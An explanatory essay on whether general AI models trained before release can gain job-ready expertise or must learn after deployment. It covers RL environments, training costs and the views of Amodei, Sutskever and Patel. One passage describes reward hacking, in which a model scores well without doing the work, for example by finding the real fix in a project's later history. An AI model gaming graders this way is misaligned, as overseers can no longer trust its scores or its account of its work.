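# General AI models and specialised knowledge workers: can training before release produce expertise that is ready for work?

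## What a model learns before release and what a worker learns on the job

A company trains a general AI model once and then offers it to every customer, so the same model may draft a contract for one and repair software for another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell such models. Most are large language models, which produce text, including computer code and the commands that operate other programs, so they can do a good deal of office work. They compete most directly with knowledge workers, such as lawyers, accountants and engineers, whose output consists mainly of documents, decisions and code.

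People learn these jobs partly at school and university, where they gain knowledge any employer can use, and partly at work, from colleagues, files and their own mistakes. A language model does nearly all its learning before any employer uses it. Researchers disagree about whether that can ever be enough to prepare it for these jobs.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, the weights, which determine what text the program produces. The weights start random, and training adjusts them. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training usually starts with pre-training, which produces a "base model", followed by post-training, which adapts the base model to practical use.

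In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), that models train on trillions of tokens and that no human sees that many words. The resulting base model has processed the rules of contract law many times, but it may well answer a question with more questions, because on the web one question often follows another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior".

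Many laboratories now add continued pre-training, also called mid-training, in which a finished base model is trained further on a large body of text from one field. At the chip company NVIDIA, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) did this for software engineering in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Their models had been pre-trained mostly on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, too short to hold a whole software project, and the training had included almost no examples of a model using tools. They trained one model on up to 500 billion more tokens in stretches of 256,000, mostly whole code repositories and records of how programmers had changed them. A fifth of the mixture was old pre-training data, replayed to preserve what the model already knew. They then put versions with and without mid-training through identical further training. The version with mid-training solved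 62.8 per cent of a set of real repair tasks in several programming languages, compared with 55.8 per cent for the version without it. On a harder set, the scores were 35.5 and 32.0 per cent. These gains are useful but modest for half a trillion tokens of training.

Post-training teaches the model to do what a user asks. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. (This happens before release, unlike the fine-tuning that a customer may do later.) The next step is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

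The practice takes place in an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tools and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the training program has no better and worse attempts to compare, and the model learns nothing. Some interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. *What Broke & Why* likens reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it can only reward and reshape attempts that the model already makes.

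The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight steps. The model first learns from worked examples, then from RL on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions. Next it practises using tools as a general agent, a coding agent and a search agent (an agent is a model that takes actions over many steps). The last step uses human judgements of quality for open-ended answers that cannot be graded by a hard check. Much of this work is manual. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that to get a model to talk sensibly about one niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, clean the text, remove duplicates and paraphrase what remains.

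A model's weights normally stop changing at release. A customer who wants something different can fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights again with a smaller set of examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. This produces a separate version for that customer. A cheaper option is in-context learning, which doesn't change the weights. Anything the user puts in the context window (the text the model can attend to at one time) affects the output for as long as it stays there. Amodei told Patel about an early model that was given a list of house prices and floor areas and continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through numbers it had not been trained on. He places in-context learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Unlike a person's long-term learning, it makes no lasting change to the model.

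### A contracts lawyer on her first day and six months later

Suppose a software company hires a lawyer to review its contracts with customers and suppliers. She has or will gain four kinds of knowledge.

General knowledge is what anyone could learn from public sources, such as the language, how businesses work and textbook contract law. Professional skill is the ability to apply that knowledge to a lawyer's work, such as spotting a dangerous clause in a forty-page draft, writing a better one and persuading the other side to accept it. A lawyer could use both equally well at another company. Written firm-specific knowledge is what her company has recorded about itself, such as its templates, its old contracts and the playbook that lists which terms it will accept. Tacit firm-specific knowledge is what her colleagues know about the company but have never written down, or could not fully put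 into words.

On her first day, a newly hired company lawyer receives a supplier's draft contract that would free the supplier from all liability for losing the company's data. She spots this at once and can draft a replacement clause, but she doesn't know what the company usually settles for. By the end of the week she has read the playbook and knows the official answer is compensation of up to two years' fees. After six months she also knows that the finance director will settle for one year's fees when nobody else can do the work, and that one large customer's lawyer strikes out the audit clause in every first draft and accepts it in the second. She learned these things by getting them wrong or by sitting near somebody who knew. Her professional skill has also grown, and she can take that part of what she learned to her next employer.

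A new worker could plausibly become productive in about six months. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Patel talks with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence. Patel guesses that the people Sutskever hires are probably "net productive" after about six months.

The stages of training match these four kinds of knowledge fairly well. Pre-training, with or without a continued stage on legal text, supplies general knowledge. Post-training supplies professional skill, since the model can practise in an RL environment. Written firm-specific knowledge can go into the context window, with no change to the weights. In a guide for legal teams, for example, Anthropic suggests asking its model Claude to mark up an agreement "against our playbook", and Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* (2026) describes how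 companies can package their preferred methods, tools and data sources for Claude.

There is no such obvious way to teach a model a firm's tacit knowledge. Fine-tuning on the department's past contracts might capture some of it, as patterns in what the company signed, but the contracts don't record the finance director's reasons. RL environments don't help much either. Barber and Denain heard of imitations of the office messaging program Slack that cost around $300,000. Practising in one teaches a model how Slack works, but not whom to message at this particular company when a deal is stuck.

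### Deployable expertise and exam scores

Deployable expertise is the ability to do a real job in a particular workplace, to the standard its users need, with no more supervision than a competent employee gets. A model that reviews sample contracts very well has not yet shown this ability, because it has not done the job in a workplace. A model that does the job only while a senior lawyer rereads every line also falls short, because it needs too much supervision. The definition allows a model to develop the ability after it starts work. First-day performance is a separate, narrower measure of how well a model does the job with only the instructions and files that a newcomer would get.

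A high exam score is neither of these, and lawyers doubt that it captures the job even when people take the exam. IAALS's *Building a Better Bar* (2020), from a legal research institute at the University of Denver, reviews half a century of surveys on what new lawyers need. In one of them, IAALS asked more than 24,000 American lawyers what a newcomer must have straight away. Keeping information confidential was named by 96.1 per cent and effective legal research by 83.7 per cent, but core knowledge of the law in the newcomer's own field by only 50.7 per cent. These surveys record opinions that nobody checked against the work itself. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the main American licensing exam, has nonetheless moved in the same direction, redesigning the exam for first use in July 2026. NCBE (2026) describes an exam that tests seven skills, including negotiation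 and advising clients, together with knowledge of the law. It still covers only general knowledge and professional skill, because a national exam cannot include questions about one company's finance director.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, used chess to explain why skill is weaker evidence of learning ability in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning, and we can expect that person to learn other things. The inference fails for a machine because its makers can give it almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A bar exam pass is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about the new lawyer. Her pass is decent evidence that she will master the playbook and, in time, learn to deal with the finance director. The model's pass shows that it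 can do bar exams, and perhaps more, depending on how the developer prepared it. Sutskever told Patel he suspects that people who build RL environments often take inspiration, probably without meaning to, from the tests on which they want the next release to do well. He thinks this could explain much of the gap between high scores and modest economic effects.

### Doing a job and being able to learn it

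The question is whether training that ends before release can give one general model expertise that is ready for work across most knowledge work, or whether an essential part of the learning has to happen afterwards, inside a field or a company. Two distinctions make this question more precise. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort the many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. The first distinction is between AI that can already do tasks and AI that can learn to do them. The second is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do.

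OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and assesses it with the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. Chollet defines intelligence by learning, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of the tasks. He adds that human intelligence is general "only in a limited sense".

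| Who defines it | Do or learn | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Do | Most work with economic value |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | The cognitive abilities of an educated adult |
| Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) | Do, though Chollet sees learning in it too | Any environment a computer could represent |
| Chollet | Learn | Human tasks |
| Sutskever, to Patel | Learn | Every job |
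| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything useful, including what humans cannot do |

Some definitions cover both learning and doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes one from 1997 that requires systems to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation. The two also overlap somewhat in practice. A model that reads the playbook in its context window and applies it has learned something, and whether that counts as doing the job out of the box depends on how much reading is allowed.

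Still, the choice of definition can decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It did not hold under those that measure skill acquisition, and it could not be settled under the economic ones without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The author did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025. Newer models might well get different verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

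Sutskever told Patel that a human being is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning, meaning learning from experience over time. He compared the system he has in mind to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows rather little and is sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job, rather than a finished one that can already do every job, and Sutskever said yes.

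### Three views and what turns on them

Amodei and like-minded developers would train one general model on such a wide range of text and tasks that it can do nearly any job as soon as it is released. Sutskever would release a model that learns quickly and have it learn each job by doing it. A third approach is to build a specialised model for each field, or even each company. The argument for this, which Goldfeder and colleagues defend, is that limited resources go further when they serve fewer tasks.

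Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The people they interviewed mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. In a December 2025 essay, Patel argued that this spending is hard to reconcile with the belief that human-like AI is near. If models will soon learn on the job, he wrote, nobody needs to train them in specific skills before release, and if they won't, AGI is not close. Amodei's answer is that laboratories build the environments to develop general ability, not to cover every skill.

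The views also call for different data. A laboratory that wants one broad model can collect public text and pay people to create tasks. A model that learns on the job needs data from the work as it happens, including corrections, and the company using it would have to allow that. A specialised model needs the archive of one field or firm, which can be hard to get because its owner may not want to share it.

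Before release, a developer can run a fixed set of tasks to measure what a model can do on arrival. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how fast a system learns an unfamiliar task, which takes repeated tests over time. A buyer choosing between a general model and a specialised one needs to try both on the same job. In the contracts department, that would mean giving each model the supplier's draft on the first day and a similar one six months later.

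## The case for training one general model broadly before release

In February 2026 Patel put most of the standing objections to this view to Dario Amodei, who has held a version of it since 2017. Amodei began with GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, which learned from roughly a billion words of what he remembers as fan fiction. OpenAI also measured how well it predicted other kinds of writing, and getting better at predicting the fiction helped little with those. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, a far wider sample of what people write. Amodei, who worked there at the time, then saw a model start to complete patterns it had not been trained on, such as the list of house prices.

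He thinks the same is now happening in RL. Laboratories began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task, and he expects models to develop general ability as the range of tasks widens. He said Anthropic collects these tasks "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill", but to get a model that can handle tasks it was not trained on.

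This follows from a memo he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever methods matter little compared with the amount of computing, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and techniques that keep the calculations numerically stable. None of these factors is specific to a field of work.

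He argues that RL fits the pattern because scores on mathematics contests rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time, and Anthropic finds the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. If a tenfold increase in training raises a score from 40 to 50 per cent, another tenfold increase raises it to 60. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer.) RL clearly adds a great deal, but OpenAI was also buying tasks in the areas where its models improved, so this is weak evidence that models improve on tasks it did not buy.

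One weakness in the comparison with text is that laboratories could get breadth by downloading the web, but nobody has an equivalent stock of RL tasks. People have to build most of them from scratch. One founder in the trade told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that narrow training fails, but it means his argument depends on how wide a mixture of tasks the laboratories can build.

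### How an RL environment trains a skill

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to review contracts. A builder sets up a simulated office with a supplier's draft, a company playbook and a word processor that the model can operate. The task consists of an instruction, such as "mark up this draft to our standard terms", and a grader. For open-ended work, the grader is often a second model that scores the result against a rubric a lawyer has helped to write. It might check whether the new draft makes the supplier liable for lost data and leaves the harmless clauses alone.

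The model then attempts the task many times, say 64. Its output involves some chance, so the attempts differ. Suppose two of them pass and score 1, and the other 62 score 0. A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group, which here is 2/64, or about 0.03. The two passes stand 0.97 above the average and each failure stands 0.03 below it. In its simplest form, the update to the weights is

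change in weights ∝ Σ (score of attempt − average score) × (direction that makes the attempt more likely)

so the program makes the two good attempts a good deal more likely and each bad one slightly less so. When all the attempts score the same, every bracket is zero, which is why such a task teaches nothing. The program repeats this over thousands of tasks.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would mix tasks that the model passes 0, 5 and 30 per cent of the time, to keep enough tasks at a useful difficulty. After some training, the tasks it always failed become learnable, and once it passes a task around 70 per cent of the time, a laboratory might drop that task and move on to harder ones. This is a small example of what Amodei is counting on, because practice on some tasks makes others learnable.

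Programming came early because programmers had already written tests that could grade a model's work. Kourabi and Patel describe how one public project, SWE-rebench, made training tasks from 450,000 old code changes in 30,000 code projects. It kept a change only if at least one of the project's own tests failed before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked. Fewer than one in twenty changes qualified, leaving 21,336 tasks. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks of this kind for its model V3.2. A legal department has plenty of signed contracts on file, but no automatic way to check whether a clause was a good one.

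Graders also go wrong. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, for instance by looking up the real fix in the project's later history. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test made of similar coding tasks. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), on China's data companies, reports that a spot check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4 per cent. Since a widely studied public test had so many faults, the tasks that start-ups sell privately probably have faults too.

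### Who builds the environments and what laboratories pay

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Bigger suppliers, such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, began by supplying human experts and labelled data and now sell environments too. Mercor bought one of the start-ups, Deeptune, in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Laboratories also build their own environments, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and to keep their training priorities secret.

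Engineers make the simulated software, but the tasks and rubrics need people who know the job. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour to attorneys in October. Company records are another source of training material. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) describes Mercor looking for start-ups that have closed or been sold, and offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their code, Slack messages, emails and meeting records. Those records can show a model how people work inside a company, which the public web mostly doesn't, but they can't teach it how any current customer works.

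A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which comes to at least several million dollars. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as shared rights. Computing can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, which sells coding environments, estimates the computing cost at about $2,400 per task in training, so a laboratory that saves money by buying a badly made $200 task may waste more than ten times its price running it.

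No public figure covers everything that laboratories spend on environments in 2026. The closest available figures are from Mercor's accounts, which 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, reports from a document seen by The Information. Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year before. About 91 per cent of it came from companies that build general models, and roughly two-thirds goes to the experts. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

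For now, supporters of this view can fairly say that these sums are small compared with the cost of computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026, which presumably includes serving customers as well as training. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on environments, as it reportedly discussed, that would be about an eighteenth of its computing bill for a full year at the first-half rate.

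### One training bill for every user

Each new lawyer has to learn to spot a missing liability clause, and an employer or law school pays for that training each time. A general model learns it once, and every copy then has the skill. A set of 500 contract-review tasks at $2,000 each, near the top of the usual range, plus $2,400 of computing per task, would cost $2.2 million. Spread over 10,000 legal departments, that is $220 each, far less than a department would pay to train one junior. Kourabi and Patel note that laboratories also reuse training material, using website copies again for later models and feeding recordings of earlier attempts back into mid-training.

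In a hypothetical but representative example that Amodei gave Patel, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, leaving a surplus of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company is spending $10 billion on the next model. Only a model with many customers can cover costs like these, so a laboratory has a commercial reason to build for everyone as well as a scientific one.

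Spreading the cost of training across customers works only for skills that many of them need. Knowing what the finance director will accept is useful to one company, so a laboratory can't spread the cost of teaching it. Amodei needs another argument for knowledge of this kind, and he relies on two things, the first of which is breadth. Training gives a model more knowledge than he has of samurai history, baseball and electronic filters, and he thinks this alone may be enough to make models better at everything. Breadth would clearly help with a contract to supply medical devices in Japan, because few lawyers know the law, the devices and the language. It is harder to see how it would help a model work out what the finance director will accept.

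His other answer is the context window. He estimates that it can hold a million tokens, which a person would need days or weeks to read, and he says coding models pick up from the code itself what a new engineer takes months to learn. He told Patel that broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning very many copies of a model as able as the best human experts. He was not sure, and said there may be gaps. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, which he regards as useful but perhaps unnecessary.

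Patel used Amodei's point about copies to argue that the models may lack something. If an AI can read a company's files in minutes and share what it knows with every other copy, and the employer runs no risk of a bad hire, companies should find it much easier to take on than a person, yet they still hire people. Amodei blamed the ordinary friction of large companies, such as legal review, security checks and explaining a new tool to 3,000 developers. He has a good case for coding, because start-ups adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before big firms did, although the model was the same. His explanation is weaker for Patel's own small business, which has no such bureaucracy and still pays people for jobs that consist entirely of text.

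### The laboratory as the learner

Some people accept that no current model learns a job the way a person does, but argue that the laboratory does the learning instead. It looks for valuable work that its model does badly, commissions tasks and graders for that work, adds them to the next training run, releases the new model and repeats the process. Each model stays fixed after release, but successive models improve.

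Parts of this loop are easy to observe. Claude Code began in early 2025 as an internal tool, and Amodei says Anthropic gets fast feedback because the people who build the model also use it all day. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes companies that buy training data testing each supplier by training with and without its data, and permanently dropping those whose data brings no gain. They have reason to be strict, since the article also describes a 5-million-yuan order, passed through layers of subcontractors, in which the first 5 per cent was careful work and the rest was padding.

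Laboratory training is wasteful but fast compared with human learning. Amodei said the models had gone in about three years from the level of a bright school pupil to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. A person takes longer, and the models did it in many subjects at once. Training may also get faster as models help with it. Language models already write the installation recipes for coding tasks and create new tasks by planting bugs in working programs. In February Amodei put the overall gain from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making this use of models to speed up development the core of its business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

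The laboratory can correct a weakness in this way only if it can see the weakness, find a way to grade it and expect enough customers to share it. The customer then waits for the next model, which may take months, whereas a junior lawyer can improve the day after being corrected. Anthropic might well discover that its models are too soft on audit clauses in general, but it has no reason to find out that one customer's lawyer always gives way on the second draft.

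### The charge that hand-built skills show a missing ability

Patel raised the best-known objection with Amodei, paraphrasing Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system with the core of human learning, he said, would not need billions of dollars and custom-made environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. On this view, the fact that laboratories build these skills in suggests that they are scaling up the wrong thing.

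Amodei conceded that models need far more examples than people, but called the difference a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He argued that evolution has already shaped the human brain, while a model starts from random weights. Training therefore has to do some of what evolution did for people as well as some of what schooling does, which makes the amount of data it needs less surprising. When Patel asked why a model that learns quickly in its context window needs the environments at all, Amodei returned to his argument about breadth. He added that more computing and data have repeatedly overcome supposed barriers in the field, such as understanding meaning or reasoning.

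The reply explains why training might be so expensive without being misguided, but it doesn't show that the training produces a model that learns new work quickly. That could be tested by counting the purpose-built tasks needed for each new kind of work. The number should fall from one kind of work to the next if Amodei is right, whereas every job will go on needing its own tasks if the objection is right. Demand for training data was still growing in late 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, but total spending can't settle the question, because laboratories would buy more data whether models learned a great deal from each task or little beyond the task itself.

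A cruder defence doesn't depend on generalisation, because a laboratory could pay to cover every occupation. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 25,000 tasks, about as many as DeepSeek used for coding, at the same $4,400 a task. The total is $110 billion, about a fifth of the up to $567 billion that Anthropic alone may spend on computing, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). So the money exists, but it would be harder to get good graders and enough experts to write them, and the jobs would keep changing while the work went on.

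### What the holders sell and what they have predicted

Amodei's company, Anthropic, earns its money by selling access to general models, so it has a financial interest in this view. It announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). Its suppliers also have an interest, since they earn more the longer models need people to teach them. Even Patel's interview carried an advertisement for Labelbox, which offers RL tasks and environments.

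None of this makes the view wrong, and Amodei has attached dates to it.

| When he said it | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An hour's talk with a model is hard to tell from talk with an educated person | 2026 |
| 2024 | AI with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner | 2026, perhaps 2027 |
| 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of lines of code | Within three to six months |
| February 2026 | AI does software engineering from end to end | One to two years |
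| February 2026 | A country of geniuses, able to edit Patel's videos as well as an editor of six months' standing | One to three years, at about even odds; ten years, at 90 per cent |
| February 2026 | AI companies take in trillions of dollars a year | Before 2030 |

Patel granted that the first of these had come true, but it left him unsatisfied because in 2023 he had assumed that a system of that kind could automate large parts of office work, and it hadn't. Amodei says the 90 per cent figure for code came true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he calls it a weak test. Writing nearly all the lines is far from doing nearly all of a programmer's tasks, which include setting up systems and writing memos, and even that is far from needing fewer programmers.

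Sales have grown much as he hoped. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and Mowshowitz reports $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. Customers clearly find the models useful as released. But revenue doesn't measure how much supervision customers still give the models, and deployable expertise depends on that.

Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says that skill already carries over to such work from checkable tasks, and at worst he expects it to carry over incompletely. Much of a contracts lawyer's work is also hard to check. She may agree to a lower liability cap to get a deal signed, and the company may not learn for years, if ever, whether that was wise.

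## The case for building a model that learns the job after it arrives

Amodei hopes a model can arrive knowing how to do nearly any job. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the field had taken up this goal partly because of two terms. "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. The second term, "pre-training", described a method that made a model better at almost everything at once and so seemed to be the way to build AGI. Sutskever thinks the two ideas "overshot the target", since no person can do everything either.

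He would therefore release something like the eager fifteen-year-old he described, and he expects it to go through a period of trial and error when it starts work. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

Sutskever cites people as evidence that such a learner is possible. Amodei thinks the gap between people and models exists because evolution did much of our training for us, and Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but could probably recognise cars well enough for driving at the age of five. Sutskever doesn't think evolution explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them reliably, so he suspects that people have a better method of learning as well as a better start. This is suggestive but not conclusive,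 because mathematics may use abilities that evolved for something else. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

A learner at work also needs some way to tell how it is doing. In the simplest kind of RL, a grader scores only the finished attempt, so a model that takes thousands of steps learns nothing until the end. A value function estimates how well things are going during the attempt, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game is over. Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function, which lets a learner driver notice mistakes without a teacher. The contracts lawyer presumably relies on hers when a negotiation starts to go badly. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks the basic problem is that models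 generalise much worse than people, like a student who has practised only for programming contests. He told Patel that he has ideas about the remedy but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge them.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel turned a similar belief into an argument about what laboratories are already doing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he considered the environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. His argument has four steps:

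1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, or they won't.
2. If they will, building these skills in beforehand is pointless, because the models could pick them up at work.
3. If they won't, they can't replace knowledge workers, whose jobs depend on what they learn at work.
4. So either the laboratories are wasting their money, or human-like AI is not close.

Patel believes that human-like AI is not close, and he sees the spending as a sign that the laboratories don't expect their models to learn well on the job either. He argues that a company about to automate its own researchers has no need to teach a model how to make a consultant's slides. He also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the environments, for which specialists supply worked examples, to the expert systems of an earlier era, which encoded specialists' thinking directly.

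Patel's case for the third step comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought the answer missed what makes people worth employing. A colleague could explain the task to a new employee in a few minutes. A company could build a training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, but the biologist would need another for her next small task, and the laboratory down the road would need its own. At the $4,400 a task used earlier for contract review, even 50 training tasks would cost $220,000 and save one laboratory some hours at the microscope.

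### Where the dilemma gives way

The second step is too strong, because a good learner may still be an expensive one. Suppose building a skill in costs C, and a model that could learn on the job would spend c to learn it at each of N workplaces. Building it in is cheaper whenever

C < N × c

If a set of Excel environments costs $5 million and learning Excel on the job would cost $50 per workplace, training the skill before release is cheaper once more than 100,000 workplaces use the model. Only one workplace needs the skill of reading the biologist's dots. Patel concedes the point for common tools such as browsers, but replies that people underrate how many of the skills in most jobs are particular to one company. This concession narrows his argument considerably. The Excel and Slack imitations that Barber and Denain heard about are weak evidence on whether models will soon learn on the job,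 since buying them would make sense either way.

The first step leaves out models that can learn on the job, but not as well as people. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did after OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it. In the December essay, he predicted that laboratories would release something under that name in 2026, and that matching people might take another 5 to 10 years. A model that learns only moderately well needs built-in skills to get started. An agent that can't operate the word processor will learn nothing about audit clauses, and no contracts department would keep it for six months to see whether it improved. New lawyers go through years of schooling before they start work for much the same reason.

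The third step assumes that a model must learn a job's particular skills through its own experience. A general model might instead learn to recognise the biologist's dots from a few labelled pictures in its context window. A reader who commented on the essay also extended the idea that the laboratory does the learning, suggesting that a large group of AI agents could notice a model's weakness, build environments for it and retrain the model, all by themselves. The model might need a thousand times more data than a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data it could still learn some jobs faster than people do. The reader admitted that it couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't fight the thousand wars it might need to learn from.

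Patel also considers the reply that all this training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn like people. He compares this to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume, and he finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve the problem. But a system can be good at research without learning as a child does. Present training suits machine-learning research unusually well because a laboratory can run and score the experiments on its own computers. The reader thought that help from such a system might compress the last 5 to 15 years of progress into 1 to 3.

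### Training as preparation for work

In 2026 Patel made the half-good learner central to his account. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that RL produces an agent that can orient itself in an unfamiliar task and try something else when it gets stuck, which makes it competent enough to do real work. He compares this with the previous stage of training, in which pre-training made models good enough to benefit from RL. He had earlier called RL environments pointless for a true learner, but he now treats them as the training that prepares a model to learn on the job.

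He sketches how this might work by the end of 2027. An agent works alongside someone for a week, and the person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, perhaps through self-distillation, in which the model practises giving the answers it would have given with the whole week in its context window. The model is then a little better at work close to what it already knew, so its next assignment can be a little less familiar. In time, most improvement would come from work after release.

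Part of his case is that laboratories waste computing. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes on serving customers, and that almost none of this improves the model, even though its real mistakes show up in customers' work. He likens the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He adds that nobody can build a simulator in which an agent could practise winning an election or a court case thousands of times.

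The main obstacle is sample efficiency, because a session that may teach a person plenty contains far too little data to train a model in the usual way. Patel's more speculative remedy is "dreaming", in which the model builds its own practice environments based on a particular user's work. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing model that would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step in the real one. Patel acknowledges that simulating a workplace is much harder than simulating an Atari game.

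The thumbs up is a weak point in this plan. It is one judgement on a week of work, and it doesn't show which decisions were good. A contracts manager might approve a week in which the agent drafted nine clauses well, without noticing that it also gave away the audit rights. Self-distillation would pass on whatever the agent had concluded from the week, right or wrong. Sutskever's value function would help if someone could build one that works outside games. Each update would also change a model that its maker had already tested for safety.

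### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think that no amount of preparation would be enough. They base this on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act. Javed presented the hypothesis at a University of Alberta seminar that Amii (2023), the province's AI institute, later wrote up. In 2026 the two left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

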